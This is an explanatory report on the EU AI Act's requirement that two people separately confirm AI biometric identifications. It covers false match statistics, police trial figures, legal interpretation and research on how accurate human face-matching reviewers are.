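# Two-person checking of AI identifications: what it requires and how far it works

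## How automated identification works and how it goes wrong

Automated identification uses software to work out whose face, fingerprint or other trace a recording contains by comparing it with many stored records. Police forces use it to find wanted people in a crowd or identify strangers in old footage, and visa offices use it to catch applicants who return under a new name. The software sometimes matches a recording to the wrong person, which can lead to a street stop or an arrest. Some laws and procedures, including the European Union's AI Act, therefore forbid staff to act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. How much the second person adds depends heavily on what sort of cases the search leaves for the two of them to check.

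### Two jobs that look alike

The same software can also do verification, which is much easier. In verification, a person claims an identity, at a passport gate or by picking up a locked phone, and the system compares them with the one record for that identity. Identification involves no such claim, so the system compares one face with everyone on file. The European Commission's *Recital 17*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, makes this distinction and treats verification as less of a concern, since identification systems may process large numbers of people who take no active part.

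The recital also separates "real-time" systems, which compare faces from a live camera with almost no delay, from "post" systems, which search pictures or video recorded earlier. This makes a large difference to how easily a checker can get corroboration, meaning evidence of identity that does not come from the images the system compared. When a live camera raises an alert, the person is usually still a few metres away, and an officer can ask for a name or a driving licence. With old footage there is nobody to ask, so investigators have to find corroboration elsewhere. Searches of recorded images are routine. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives the Home Office's figure for Britain as more than 25,000 a month on the Police National Database.

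### One search, step by step

A camera captures a face, and the software extracts features from the image and turns them into a template. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as an abstract mathematical representation. The software compares the new template with those of the stored photographs, and each comparison produces a similarity score.

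The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these algorithms, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) against treating the scores as probabilities. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000.

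The system then reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold. The operator chooses this threshold, often on the vendor's advice. Raising it falsely matches fewer strangers but misses more of the people the search is for. Lowering it does the reverse, so with a given algorithm, changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error.

The system outputs either an alert or a list of candidates. Live systems raise an alert only when a score reaches the threshold. Investigators working from old footage have traditionally had the system return a fixed number of candidates, the most similar records in ranked order, however low their scores. If the person in the footage is not in the database, the system still returns a full list, and every name on it is wrong. These lists can be long. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues,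 2026) recounts the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face search. The Michigan State Police worked from 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the ninth.

Only then does a person look, and after that someone acts or decides not to.

### How small error rates grow

A genuine match is a reported match between two samples of the same person, and a false match is one between samples of two different people. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. This rate is per comparison, and one search involves as many comparisons as there are records.

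Suppose the false match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* records, none of them belonging to the person in the picture. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one record reaches the threshold is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. With a false match rate of one in a million, about one in a thousand searches of 1,000 records returns a false match. The chance is nearly 10% with 100,000 records and 63% with a million, and with 12 million a false match is almost certain. NIST calls this chance the false positive identification rate, or false alarm rate.

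In a hypothetical example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the algorithm confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons but two men only once in ten million. For searches of 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, the formula predicts about 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men, even though the database holds fewer women. The formula does not hold for some products, because their developers adjust scores to the database or search it through an index instead of comparing every pair. These products' false alarm rates may stay flat as the database grows.

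The expected number of false matches also grows with the number of people scanned. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log of its live facial recognition operations in London, lists a watchlist of 16,843 and an estimated 18,285 faces seen in six hours at Ilford on 6 January. Those figures give about 308 million possible pairings. A false match rate of one in a million would have produced about 300 false alerts, but officers received twelve alerts, all of them correct. The threshold was evidently strict, and many of the pairings would have been easy to rule out because the two people differed in sex or age.

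### What a checker sees: the Western Australian trial

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from marked vans between 22 June and 31 October 2026, in 100 deployments at 43 locations. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts (9 of them incorrect) and 122 arrests. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported interim police figures from September that show much the same pattern. The table compares both sets of figures with a British trial.

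| Trial | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, per scan | Wrong, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, to September 2026 | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, final | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The force publishes its error rate as 0.00065%, and Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* repeated the number as a "false match rate". NIST defines that rate per comparison, but this figure is per face, which makes it closer to a false alarm rate. It is useful to a passer-by, whose chance of setting off a wrong alert was about 1 in 150,000. An officer checking alerts needs the last column instead. The officer never deals with the million or so people who set off no alert, and about one in 32 of the alerts was wrong.

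The last column also depends on how many listed people happen to walk past, which no algorithm controls. If a tenth as many had walked past in Western Australia, with the same nine errors, roughly a quarter of the alerts would have been wrong. The British Transport Police pilot is the extreme case, because it produced no correct alerts, as the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Yet its error rate per scan was about the same as the 0.0003% that London's Metropolitan Police had claimed over three million faces, a figure reported in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

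Older systems were far less accurate. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that 2,554 of South Wales Police's 2,632 alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff were wrong. By 2022 the force recorded no false alerts. Someone who approved every alert without looking would have been wrong 97% of the time in Cardiff but right 97% of the time in Western Australia, where a supervisor would find the habit much harder to notice.

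Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reports that, according to police commissioner Col Blanch, none of the nine wrongly flagged people was arrested or complained, and each wrong alert led to a conversation and some questions. Taken literally, this means officers looked at the images in all nine cases and still approached the person, who was cleared only by the conversation in the street. Alternatively, the count may leave out alerts that officers dismissed at the screen. The published totals fit both readings, which imply very different things about how well the visual check worked.

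Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia rejects the force's percentage and would judge the system by how many of the 122 arrests end in conviction. That seems to me to measure something other than the accuracy of identification, since a court can acquit a person the camera recognised correctly. None of these figures includes misses, the listed people who walked past without an alert.

### Why a false match is usually a look-alike

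A search ranks people by resemblance as the algorithm measures it. The strangers who reach a checker are therefore the few, out of thousands or millions, whose templates matched most closely, not a random sample.

Larger databases supply closer lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 booking photographs of Black men for each of eight targets, after removing the target's own pictures. They put the top-scoring stranger from each collection in a six-photo line-up. Witnesses were more likely to pick the stranger when he came from a larger collection, and they were more confident in that choice. Those witnesses worked from memory, whereas a checker has both pictures in view, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the mechanism should. Earlier work that the paper cites found that as a database grows, strangers' scores rise while the scores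 of genuine pairs barely change.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches, but those that remain are the most deceptive. Edakoth and colleagues tested this with four commercial algorithms and found that untrained reviewers accepted false matches from the strictest band more than twice as often as those from the loosest. A human check is still worth having because a person can notice things an algorithm may ignore, such as a scar or a tattoo.

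These errors affect some groups more than others. For one algorithm at one fixed threshold, NIST measured a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The photographs were good frontal portraits, so blurred footage cannot explain the difference. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police figures involved Black people, though the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

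### How accurate the algorithms are now

Edakoth and colleagues, citing NIST's March 2026 report, write that modern algorithms for one-to-one comparison can miss fewer than 1% of genuine pairs while keeping the false match rate below one in a million. These figures apply to images typical of government use.

One-to-many results are meaningful only when reported with a false alarm rate. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in NIST's 2024 round, at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Accuracy has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a rival vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's largest test, against 12 million identities, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Fingerprint searches are more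 accurate still. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* describes a NIST result in which IDEMIA's fingerprint search had a miss rate of 0.03% against 1.6 million images, at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand or lower.

A false alarm rate of one in a thousand is respectable for a visa office but would be far too high on a busy street. At that rate, the Western Australian vans would have produced nearly 1,400 false alerts instead of nine. The force, which also used an NEC algorithm, says it set a conservative threshold. That threshold caused an unknown number of extra misses. A checker therefore cannot tell from a laboratory score how many of today's alerts are wrong.

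### Where the two checkers come in

Both checkers review the system's output before anyone acts on it. With a live camera, the first may be an operator at a screen and the second an officer near the van. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists operators who monitor the feeds, engagement officers who adjudicate alerts, and a supervisor. With old footage, the first checker often reads down a candidate list and picks one face, and the second receives that face paired with the image from the footage. By then, both the software and the first checker have selected the face for its resemblance to the person in the footage.

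Two people checking the software's result can stop a false match, but they cannot recover a person the search missed. Under a unanimity rule, which allows action only if both confirm, either checker can also block action by rejecting a genuine match. Unless someone brings in corroborating evidence, the checkers compare the same two pictures as the software did, so if a similar jaw and hairline produced the high score, the same resemblance can mislead them too.

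## What the rules ask of the two checkers

The most prominent two-person rule is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law regulating AI systems by risk. The Act calls the organisation that uses an identification system the "deployer" and the company that supplies it the "provider".

The rule will not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days beforehand. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, confirms the new date. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, shows no change to the article's wording.

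Some systems may escape the rule even after that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This test applies to each type and model, so a shop that buys an old, unaltered model in 2028 might also avoid the rule. Public authorities cannot rely on this indefinitely, because the original Act gave them until August 2030 to comply.

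### Article 14(5), phrase by phrase

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must identify oversight measures, and either build them into the system or leave them for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 5 requires these measures to ensure that nobody acts on an unconfirmed identification. A provider could have the software withhold a name until two people have logged in and approved it, or put the two-person rule in the manual.

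The phrase "no action or decision" is very broad. Two other rules in the Act, on live and recorded police searches, forbid only decisions that have an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, and rest solely on the system's output. Article 14(5) has no such limit, so read literally, it covers an officer who approaches someone to ask their name, or a guard who follows a shopper. This is awkward for live cameras, because both checkers would have to confirm the match before an officer could start the kind of conversation that seems to have cleared the wrongly flagged people in Western Australia.

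The ban covers only action "on the basis of the identification", so an officer who recognises a wanted man unaided is free to stop him. The rule is less clear when a match leads to other evidence. Suppose a search produces a name, a detective puts that person's photograph in a line-up, and a witness picks it. The arrest then rests on the witness, but the detective held the line-up because of the match. On the more natural reading, two people should have confirmed the match before the witness saw the line-up.

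A "natural person" is a human being, so a second algorithm cannot serve as a checker. *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which explains the rule, adds that the two people may come from different organisations and that one may be the system's operator. A shop could therefore pair its guard with an analyst at the company that sold it the cameras. That company has an interest in the alerts looking accurate, but Article 14 does not disqualify its analyst.

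The Act requires both checkers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", but it does not define these terms or set an examination, minimum hours of training or maximum error rate. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* repeat some advice from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The board wants the person overseeing a face recognition system to understand its limits and interpret its results properly. It also wants employers to counteract automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated answer without weighing the other evidence, and says that time pressure and fear for one's career make this bias worse. Most of this sensible advice concerns the software and working conditions. Telling two similar strangers apart is a different skill, which someone could still lack after a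 course on similarity scores.

"Authority" is easier to define, because Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A checker does not have that authority if a sergeant can ignore their refusal.

The Act also requires the match to be "separately verified and confirmed". "Verified" here refers to a check by a person, not to the one-to-one comparison at a passport gate. Each checker has to examine the match and then approve it, so a supervisor who signs without opening the images has confirmed the match but not verified it. "Separately" also seems to exclude two colleagues who look at one screen and decide together.

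### Whether the second checker may know the first one's answer

The Act does not settle what "separately" means. It could mean only that each person makes their own comparison, or that each does so without knowing the other's answer, which would make the second comparison a blind check.

The purpose of the rule favours the stricter reading, because a second checker who knows that a colleague has already said yes may just agree, and the second check then adds very little. But under Recital 73, the requirement should not create unnecessary burden or delay, and a blind check takes more organising. If legislators had wanted a blind check, they could also have asked for it in a few words. The looser reading therefore looks more likely to prevail, though only the EU's Court of Justice can decide the point with binding force. The Commission may address it sooner, in the separate guidelines it is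 preparing that will cover human oversight. Technical standards offer little help so far, because by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of those planned for high-risk systems, and it deals with quality management.

Hiding the first checker's answer from the second is also difficult. A match that the first checker rejects normally goes no further, so the second checker receives only approved matches and can infer the first verdict from being asked at all. To prevent this, the organisation would have to send every match to both people or mix some rejected matches in with the approved ones. Either way, staff would spend time on checks that cannot change the outcome.

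### What the log has to record

The European Commission's *Article 12*, in its wording before the amendment, says the system must be able to log when each search began and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

According to Recital 73, it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically. A log entry can therefore replace a signed form, but both people still have to check the identification, not just click to confirm it.

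An inspector could not tell from the required entries whether that happened. The entries identify the checkers, but they need not include what each decided, how long each spent on the images, or whether the second knew the first's decision. These entries are a minimum, so a careful deployer can record all of this. The deployer must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short if a wrongful arrest takes a year to reach court.

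### Five cases

The two-person rule applies only to "remote biometric identification systems". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) break the definition into three conditions: the system must be intended to identify people, do so without their active involvement, and compare their biometric data with a reference database. The table applies these conditions to five common uses, leaving aside for now the exemption for police and border authorities.

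| Use | Does the rule apply? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Airport passport gate | No | The gate compares the traveller with one passport photograph |
| Live street camera | Yes, where the law permits the use at all | Passers-by take no active part |
| Search of old CCTV footage | Yes | The person in the footage takes no active part |
| Supermarket watchlist | Yes with ceiling cameras, doubtful at an entry gate | Whether shoppers knowingly present their faces |
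| Crime-scene fingerprint search | Yes, if the software counts as AI | Whoever left the print is absent |

The passport gate stays outside the rule only while it does nothing else. If it also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database, the European Commission's draft treats it as remote identification. The same draft excludes a stadium entrance that screens visitors against a blacklist, because the visitor steps up to the camera. The air traveller also steps up to the camera, so the two examples are hard to reconcile unless people have to knowingly take part in each search separately.

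The Act bans most live identification by police in public places. The exceptions cover searches for missing people, victims of certain crimes and suspects in listed serious crimes, as well as imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, but a country must also pass a law to allow such use. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives mobile police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall as an example of what the Act forbids. A police force in the EU therefore could not simply copy the Western Australian vans. Live police searches that fit an exception are still high-risk, so the two-person rule applies to them as well.

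For old footage, the Act requires a court or similar authority to approve some searches, such as tracing a known suspect's movements from camera to camera. A first attempt to identify a face in burglary footage does not need this approval, but it still needs two checkers. Software that only groups the faces in footage from one crime scene, without using an outside database, needs neither approval nor two checkers.

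The draft has no example of a shop watchlist, but cameras on a supermarket ceiling seem to meet all three conditions, like the draft's surveillance cameras in a metro station. It does not matter if the system never establishes the shopper's legal name. If the shop moved the camera to a gate where each customer has to stop and face it, the shop would be exempt from the two-person rule by the logic of the stadium example, even with the same watchlist, software and mistakes.

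Few people think of fingerprints as remote, but the draft treats a print from a crime scene as identification without active involvement, because its owner is not there to take part. Older software may not be covered, because the European Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) first require that the product be an AI system.

The boundary depends much more on how far a search intrudes into people's lives than on how likely it is to be wrong. When police photograph an arrested man in custody and search a database for his face, the draft places the search outside the definition because he is present and involved. But the search is one-to-many, so a large database can return a look-alike even for a good custody photograph, and Article 14(5) doesn't require anyone to check that result.

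### The exemption for police and borders

The second part of Article 14(5) lifts the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police chief cannot make that judgement alone, because the exemption needs a basis in law. It is unclear whether the law has to mention the two-person rule by name, or how strong the reasons for an exemption must be.

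Recital 73 justifies the exemption only by the "specificities" of these fields. The most obvious practical reason is speed. Someone who sets off a live alert may be gone in a minute, and even that short a delay matters in a terrorist attack. A small border post may also have only one trained officer on duty at night. A second checker also sometimes rejects a genuine match, which is serious when the person is dangerous.

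The staffing argument is weaker for large forces. The Western Australian trial produced about three alerts per deployment, and its teams already included an operator at a screen and officers nearby. Searches of recorded images are far more numerous, but the extra work is still manageable. If each of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches of Britain's Police National Database needed a five-minute second check, the checks would take about 2,100 hours a month, or some 14 full-time staff for the whole country. The true figure would be lower, since only matches that the first checker accepted would need a second check. The need for speed is a better argument, but it supports waiving the second check only in emergencies, not in routine work such as searches of last month's burglary footage.

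One argument against the exemption is that it is available in the fields where an incorrect match can do the most harm. Recital 73 justifies the second checker by the significant consequences of such a match. A shop can throw a person out, but the police can jail them, and an immigration office can refuse them asylum. The European Commission's *Recital 32* calls live police identification in public "particularly intrusive" and warns of biased results. If a country used the exemption in full, a detective looking for a murder suspect could have a match checked by one colleague or by nobody. The rule would still bind a public broadcaster that searches its archive for footage of politicians, since the Commission's draft lists that use as high-risk.

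An exempt force would still have to follow the rest of Article 14 and the ban on adverse legal decisions that rest solely on the system's output. The Commission's examples of what could satisfy that ban include checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time. An alibi can expose a false match even if everyone who compares the faces accepts it.

It may be difficult to find out which countries use the exemption. The duty it waives does not apply until December 2027. A government that authorises live police identification must notify the Commission within 30 days, and the Commission then publishes the law, but Article 14 does not require this for the exemption. A waiver in a general police or immigration act could therefore attract little notice. The Act also lets member states adopt stricter laws on remote identification.

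### Second reviewers elsewhere

Some American rules require two-person checks in police work, which the EU lets its member states waive. Utah's 2021 statute on government face recognition requires a trained employee who finds a likely match to get a second opinion from another trained person, and the state's public safety department may report the match only if both agree. Detroit's police policy requires a second examiner to review a candidate match and a supervisor to approve it before the detective receives it as a lead.

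Maryland's 2024 law instead relies on one trained person to verify the result, and a match cannot by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Police also need independently obtained evidence. This probably protects better against close look-alikes than a second checker does, since a close look-alike can fool both checkers. But the protection depends on the other evidence being truly independent, and a witness who picks the look-alike out of a line-up may be responding to the same resemblance as the software.

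Officers at INTERPOL, the international police organisation, examine the results of searches in its face database. They report a potential candidate, no candidate or an inconclusive result to the country that sent the image. A potential candidate is only a possible identification, so the national police still have more work to do.

Fingerprint examiners have the longest experience of second checks. Their standard procedure is ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). In the last step, another examiner repeats the comparison, so "verification" means a check by a person, as it does in Article 14(5). Ordinary verification allows the second examiner to know the first conclusion, while "blind verification" does not. Many laboratories verify every identification but not every exclusion, so the second examiner can often guess what the first one decided. The drafters of the AI Act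 could have borrowed the distinction between ordinary and blind verification, which would have made "separately" much less ambiguous.

### The argument for two checkers

Recital 73 explains why a false match is serious, but it does not explain why a second person would prevent one. The reasoning behind all these rules seems to need four premises:

1. One competent person catches many of the false matches that a system reports.
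2. The two people's errors are largely independent, so the second often catches what the first missed.
3. Each of them really checks, and does not just adopt the system's answer or the other person's.
4. A doubt from either of them stops the action.

If all four are true, a second checker greatly reduces the number of false matches accepted. Suppose each person wrongly accepts one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both accept one in 25. If the second person always repeats the first one's mistakes, both accept one in five, and the deployer pays an extra salary without reducing errors.

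Article 14(5) supports the three premises to different degrees. The requirements for "competence" and "training" relate to the first, but a deployer could meet any reasonable training standard and still employ people who are poor at comparing faces. The word "separately" is meant to secure the second, but separate work does not guarantee independent errors. The third depends on what the checkers actually do, which the required log entries do not show.

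The fourth is the easiest to write into law, but the Act still leaves a gap. It requires confirmation by "at least two" people, not by everyone who looked. If one checker says yes and another says no, a deployer could ask a third, get a second yes, and claim to have met the requirement. Utah's rule leaves less room for this because it ties the report to agreement between the first and second reviewers.

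## Competence: how well one person can catch a false match

The first premise is that one competent person catches many of the false matches a system reports. Experiments partly support this. With clear photographs, even untrained people reject most false matches, but also many genuine ones. Skill also varies widely, and an employer can learn little about it from a job title, years of service or a training certificate.

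### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Most people can recognise a friend in bad light or a blurred photograph, but this ability does not extend to strangers. According to *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (2016), people find it very difficult to match two photographs of an unfamiliar face, even when both were taken on the same day in good light and there is no time limit.

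The usual explanation is that one person's face varies widely between pictures, depending on the lens, camera distance, light, expression and age. Friends have seen hundreds of these variations and know which to ignore. Someone comparing two pictures of a stranger can't tell whether the nose looks narrower because it belongs to someone else or because the camera was closer.

Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, put average accuracy on many such tasks at 60% to 90%, where guessing would give 50%. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that error rates of 10% to 20% are common in ideal conditions, even among professionals. People are also inconsistent from one day to the next. In an earlier experiment that Carragher and Hancock describe, participants judged the same 200 pairs on three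 consecutive days. They judged about 90% of the pairs correctly each day, but only 75% to 80% correctly on all three days.

### Separating skill from caution

A single accuracy figure can be misleading, because someone who rejects every match will catch every false one without any skill. Signal detection theory therefore uses two measures. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well a person tells genuine matches from false ones. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they require before answering "same person".

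Let *H* be the share of genuine matches a person confirms and *F* the share of false matches they accept. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who is guessing confirms true and false matches equally often, which gives a *d*′ of 0. A positive *c* means the person leans towards answering "different people", and a negative *c* means they lean towards "same person".

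Suppose a checker confirms 67% of genuine matches and accepts 21% of false ones. The two *z* values are 0.440 and −0.806, so sensitivity (*d*′) is about 1.25 and response bias (*c*) is about 0.18. A supervisor tells the checker to be more careful, and the checker then accepts only 5% of false matches. If sensitivity stays the same, the share of genuine matches confirmed drops to about 35%. The checker is now safer for innocent people, but rejects most genuine matches and is no better at comparing faces.

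### Untrained reviewers and commercial algorithms

The figures of 67% and 21% come from Edakoth and colleagues, who ran the most direct test of the first premise. They took passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people, had four commercial algorithms compare them, and removed the twins. They sorted the pairs of strangers into three bands by similarity score. Pairs in the lower band would count as matches at a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000, but not at one in 10,000. Pairs in the higher band would still count as matches at one in 100,000, but not at one in a million.

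Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged twelve pairs chosen using one of the algorithms, with three pairs from each band and three genuine matches. They saw no score or verdict from the software, and answered on a seven-point scale from certain the people were different to certain they were the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different", which suits a rule that requires positive confirmation.

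The volunteers accepted 8.5% of false matches from the lower band and 21% from the higher band. The published sensitivity and criterion imply that they accepted about 10% from the middle band. Sensitivity fell from 1.81 in the lower band to 1.24 in the higher one. Untrained people therefore caught roughly four out of five of the most deceptive false matches, which supports the premise, but they confirmed only 67% of the genuine matches.

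The Western Australian trial produced 283 correct alerts and nine wrong ones. A checker with these error rates would have stopped about seven of the nine wrong alerts, but also rejected about 93 of the correct ones. The figure of 93 is probably too high, because the researchers chose genuine pairs with scores just above the strictest threshold.

The paper also reports that the criterion, *c*, fell from 0.46 to 0.18 between the lower and higher bands, and interprets this as the reviewers leaning less towards "different people". That is doubtful, and the simpler explanation is that the strangers in the higher band looked more alike. The reviewers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band each came from. The calculation also uses the same genuine pairs for every band, so when people accept more false matches, *c* automatically falls by half as much as *d*′.

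The experiment's design limits how far its results apply elsewhere. The researchers picked the three highest-scoring pairs in each band, so a typical false match from the same band should be easier to catch. Most of the other limits make the volunteers look more accurate than checkers at work would be. All the photographs were sharp frontal portraits, unlike most security footage. Nine of the twelve pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different", whereas an officer who sees 97 correct alerts in every hundred may come to expect a match. A database of millions would also contain closer look-alikes than one of 2,100. In practice, checkers often see the system's answer, which can bias them towards it.

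### Strict thresholds and different algorithms

The few false matches that get past a strict threshold are harder for people to reject, because what the algorithm scores as similar partly overlaps with what people see as similar. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings can therefore increase risk where an organisation relies on human oversight.

These figures suggest that a strict threshold is still much safer overall. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept nearly 90 of them. A rate of one in 100,000 produces about ten, and the reviewers would accept two or three. But tightening the threshold loses some of the benefit of the human check, and a checker who did well under a loose threshold may do noticeably worse under a strict one, through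 no fault of their own.

The choice of algorithm also seemed to affect how well reviewers caught false matches. All four algorithms missed about 1% of genuine pairs or fewer at the study's thresholds, but reviewers' sensitivity in the higher band ranged from 1.06 to 1.44. These figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth.

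One possible reason is that some algorithms rely on the same features as people, so their mistakes look convincing, while others make mistakes that a person finds obvious. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) found signs that people and software judge faces differently. For pairs of different people, the more alike ten open-source algorithms rated two faces, the less alike humans tended to find them, although the correlation was weak (−0.19) and the test had only seven such pairs. The comparison between the four commercial algorithms also rests on few faces. Each algorithm contributed just three pairs to the higher band, so one unusually close look-alike could have changed its result considerably, however many volunteers saw the pair. A police force choosing between products would do better to repeat the test with many more false matches than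 to rely on this ranking.

### Passport officers, examiners and super-recognisers

Passport officers compare strangers' faces every day but still miss false matches. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 of them at their own desks in Sydney. The officers compared students who came to the desk with a photograph on a laptop, which showed either the student or someone else. They wrongly accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones. The test was easy in some ways, since the photographs were only days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small and varied group of students. On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79%, about the same as the general public's 81%. Length of service made no difference in either test.

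A year later, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested a task closer to checking a database search. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that the applicant was not there. Passport staff who reviewed such lists at work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained participants 47.6%. Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. That person would have caught no fraudsters but also accused no innocent applicants, so the two kinds of error need separate figures.

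Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1% on the same lists, much better than the others. They missed the applicant about as often but picked the wrong face much less often, which is the error a second checker is supposed to prevent. Forensic face examiners compare faces feature by feature, sometimes for days, and may testify in court. The other well-known experts are super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Some police forces recruit them.

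*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared these groups on 20 very difficult pairs of faces. It measured accuracy as the area under the curve, the chance that a person rates a random genuine pair as more alike than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Towler and colleagues used the same measure for a European proficiency test of 20 pairs that resembled forensic casework, and gave seven super-recognisers a separate test with candidate lists.

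| Group | Very difficult pairs (Phillips) | Casework-style pairs (Towler) | Candidate lists, correct answers (White; Towler for super-recognisers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 0.91 | 69% |
| Reviewers, who make faster checks | 0.87 | not tested | 48% |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Students and other novices | 0.68 | 0.76 | 48% |

These averages slightly exaggerate the effect of expertise, because in the first test examiners had three months and their usual tools, while students did everything in one session. Motivation may also matter. *Solving the Border Control Problem* (2016) cites an earlier study in which examiners beat students on all three tests, but on only one did they beat colleagues whose jobs did not involve comparing faces.

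Individuals also vary widely around these averages. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, every specialist group included someone who did worse than the typical student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. Among the passport staff and examiners who worked through candidate lists, accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%. Requiring an examiner would raise average accuracy, but it would not guarantee that the examiner on duty is accurate.

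### How sure a checker has to be

Examiners and super-recognisers are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers leaned strongly towards "same person", and that in nearly a third of their errors they were confident that two different people were the same. The examiners made no such errors. They also answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, which super-recognisers almost never did. Towler and colleagues suggest using super-recognisers for urgent work in which missing someone is the main danger, such as surveillance, and examiners where a mistake could change someone's life. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) supports the advice about urgent work, since super-recognisers were far more accurate than examiners when both saw the faces for only two seconds. But a leaning towards "same person" is a serious drawback in a check meant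 to stop false matches.

The AI Act requires each checker to confirm the match but does not specify how sure they must be, and error rates depend heavily on this. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) lists how all 57 examiners in the 2018 comparison judged each pair. If any leaning towards "same person" counts as confirmation, the examiners accepted 13.6% of the false pairs and confirmed 78.5% of the genuine ones. Counting only the strongest answer lowers those figures to 0.9% and 23%. These pairs were unusually difficult, so both kinds of error should be rarer in ordinary work.

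The same paper argues that examiners' language makes the evidence sound much stronger than it is. The paper measures strength with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the pictures show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people. On some forensic scales, "strong support" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. In the 2018 test, even the most convincing pair showing the same person had a ratio of only about 27.

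### Whether training helps

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven courses for police, passport and border staff and tested four of them. Two one-hour online courses produced no improvement. Neither did a half-day classroom course, although 93% of the 204 government trainees tested believed they had improved. A three-day course for British police staff produced small gains on some tests but not others. Many organisations nevertheless accept attendance at such a course as proof of competence.

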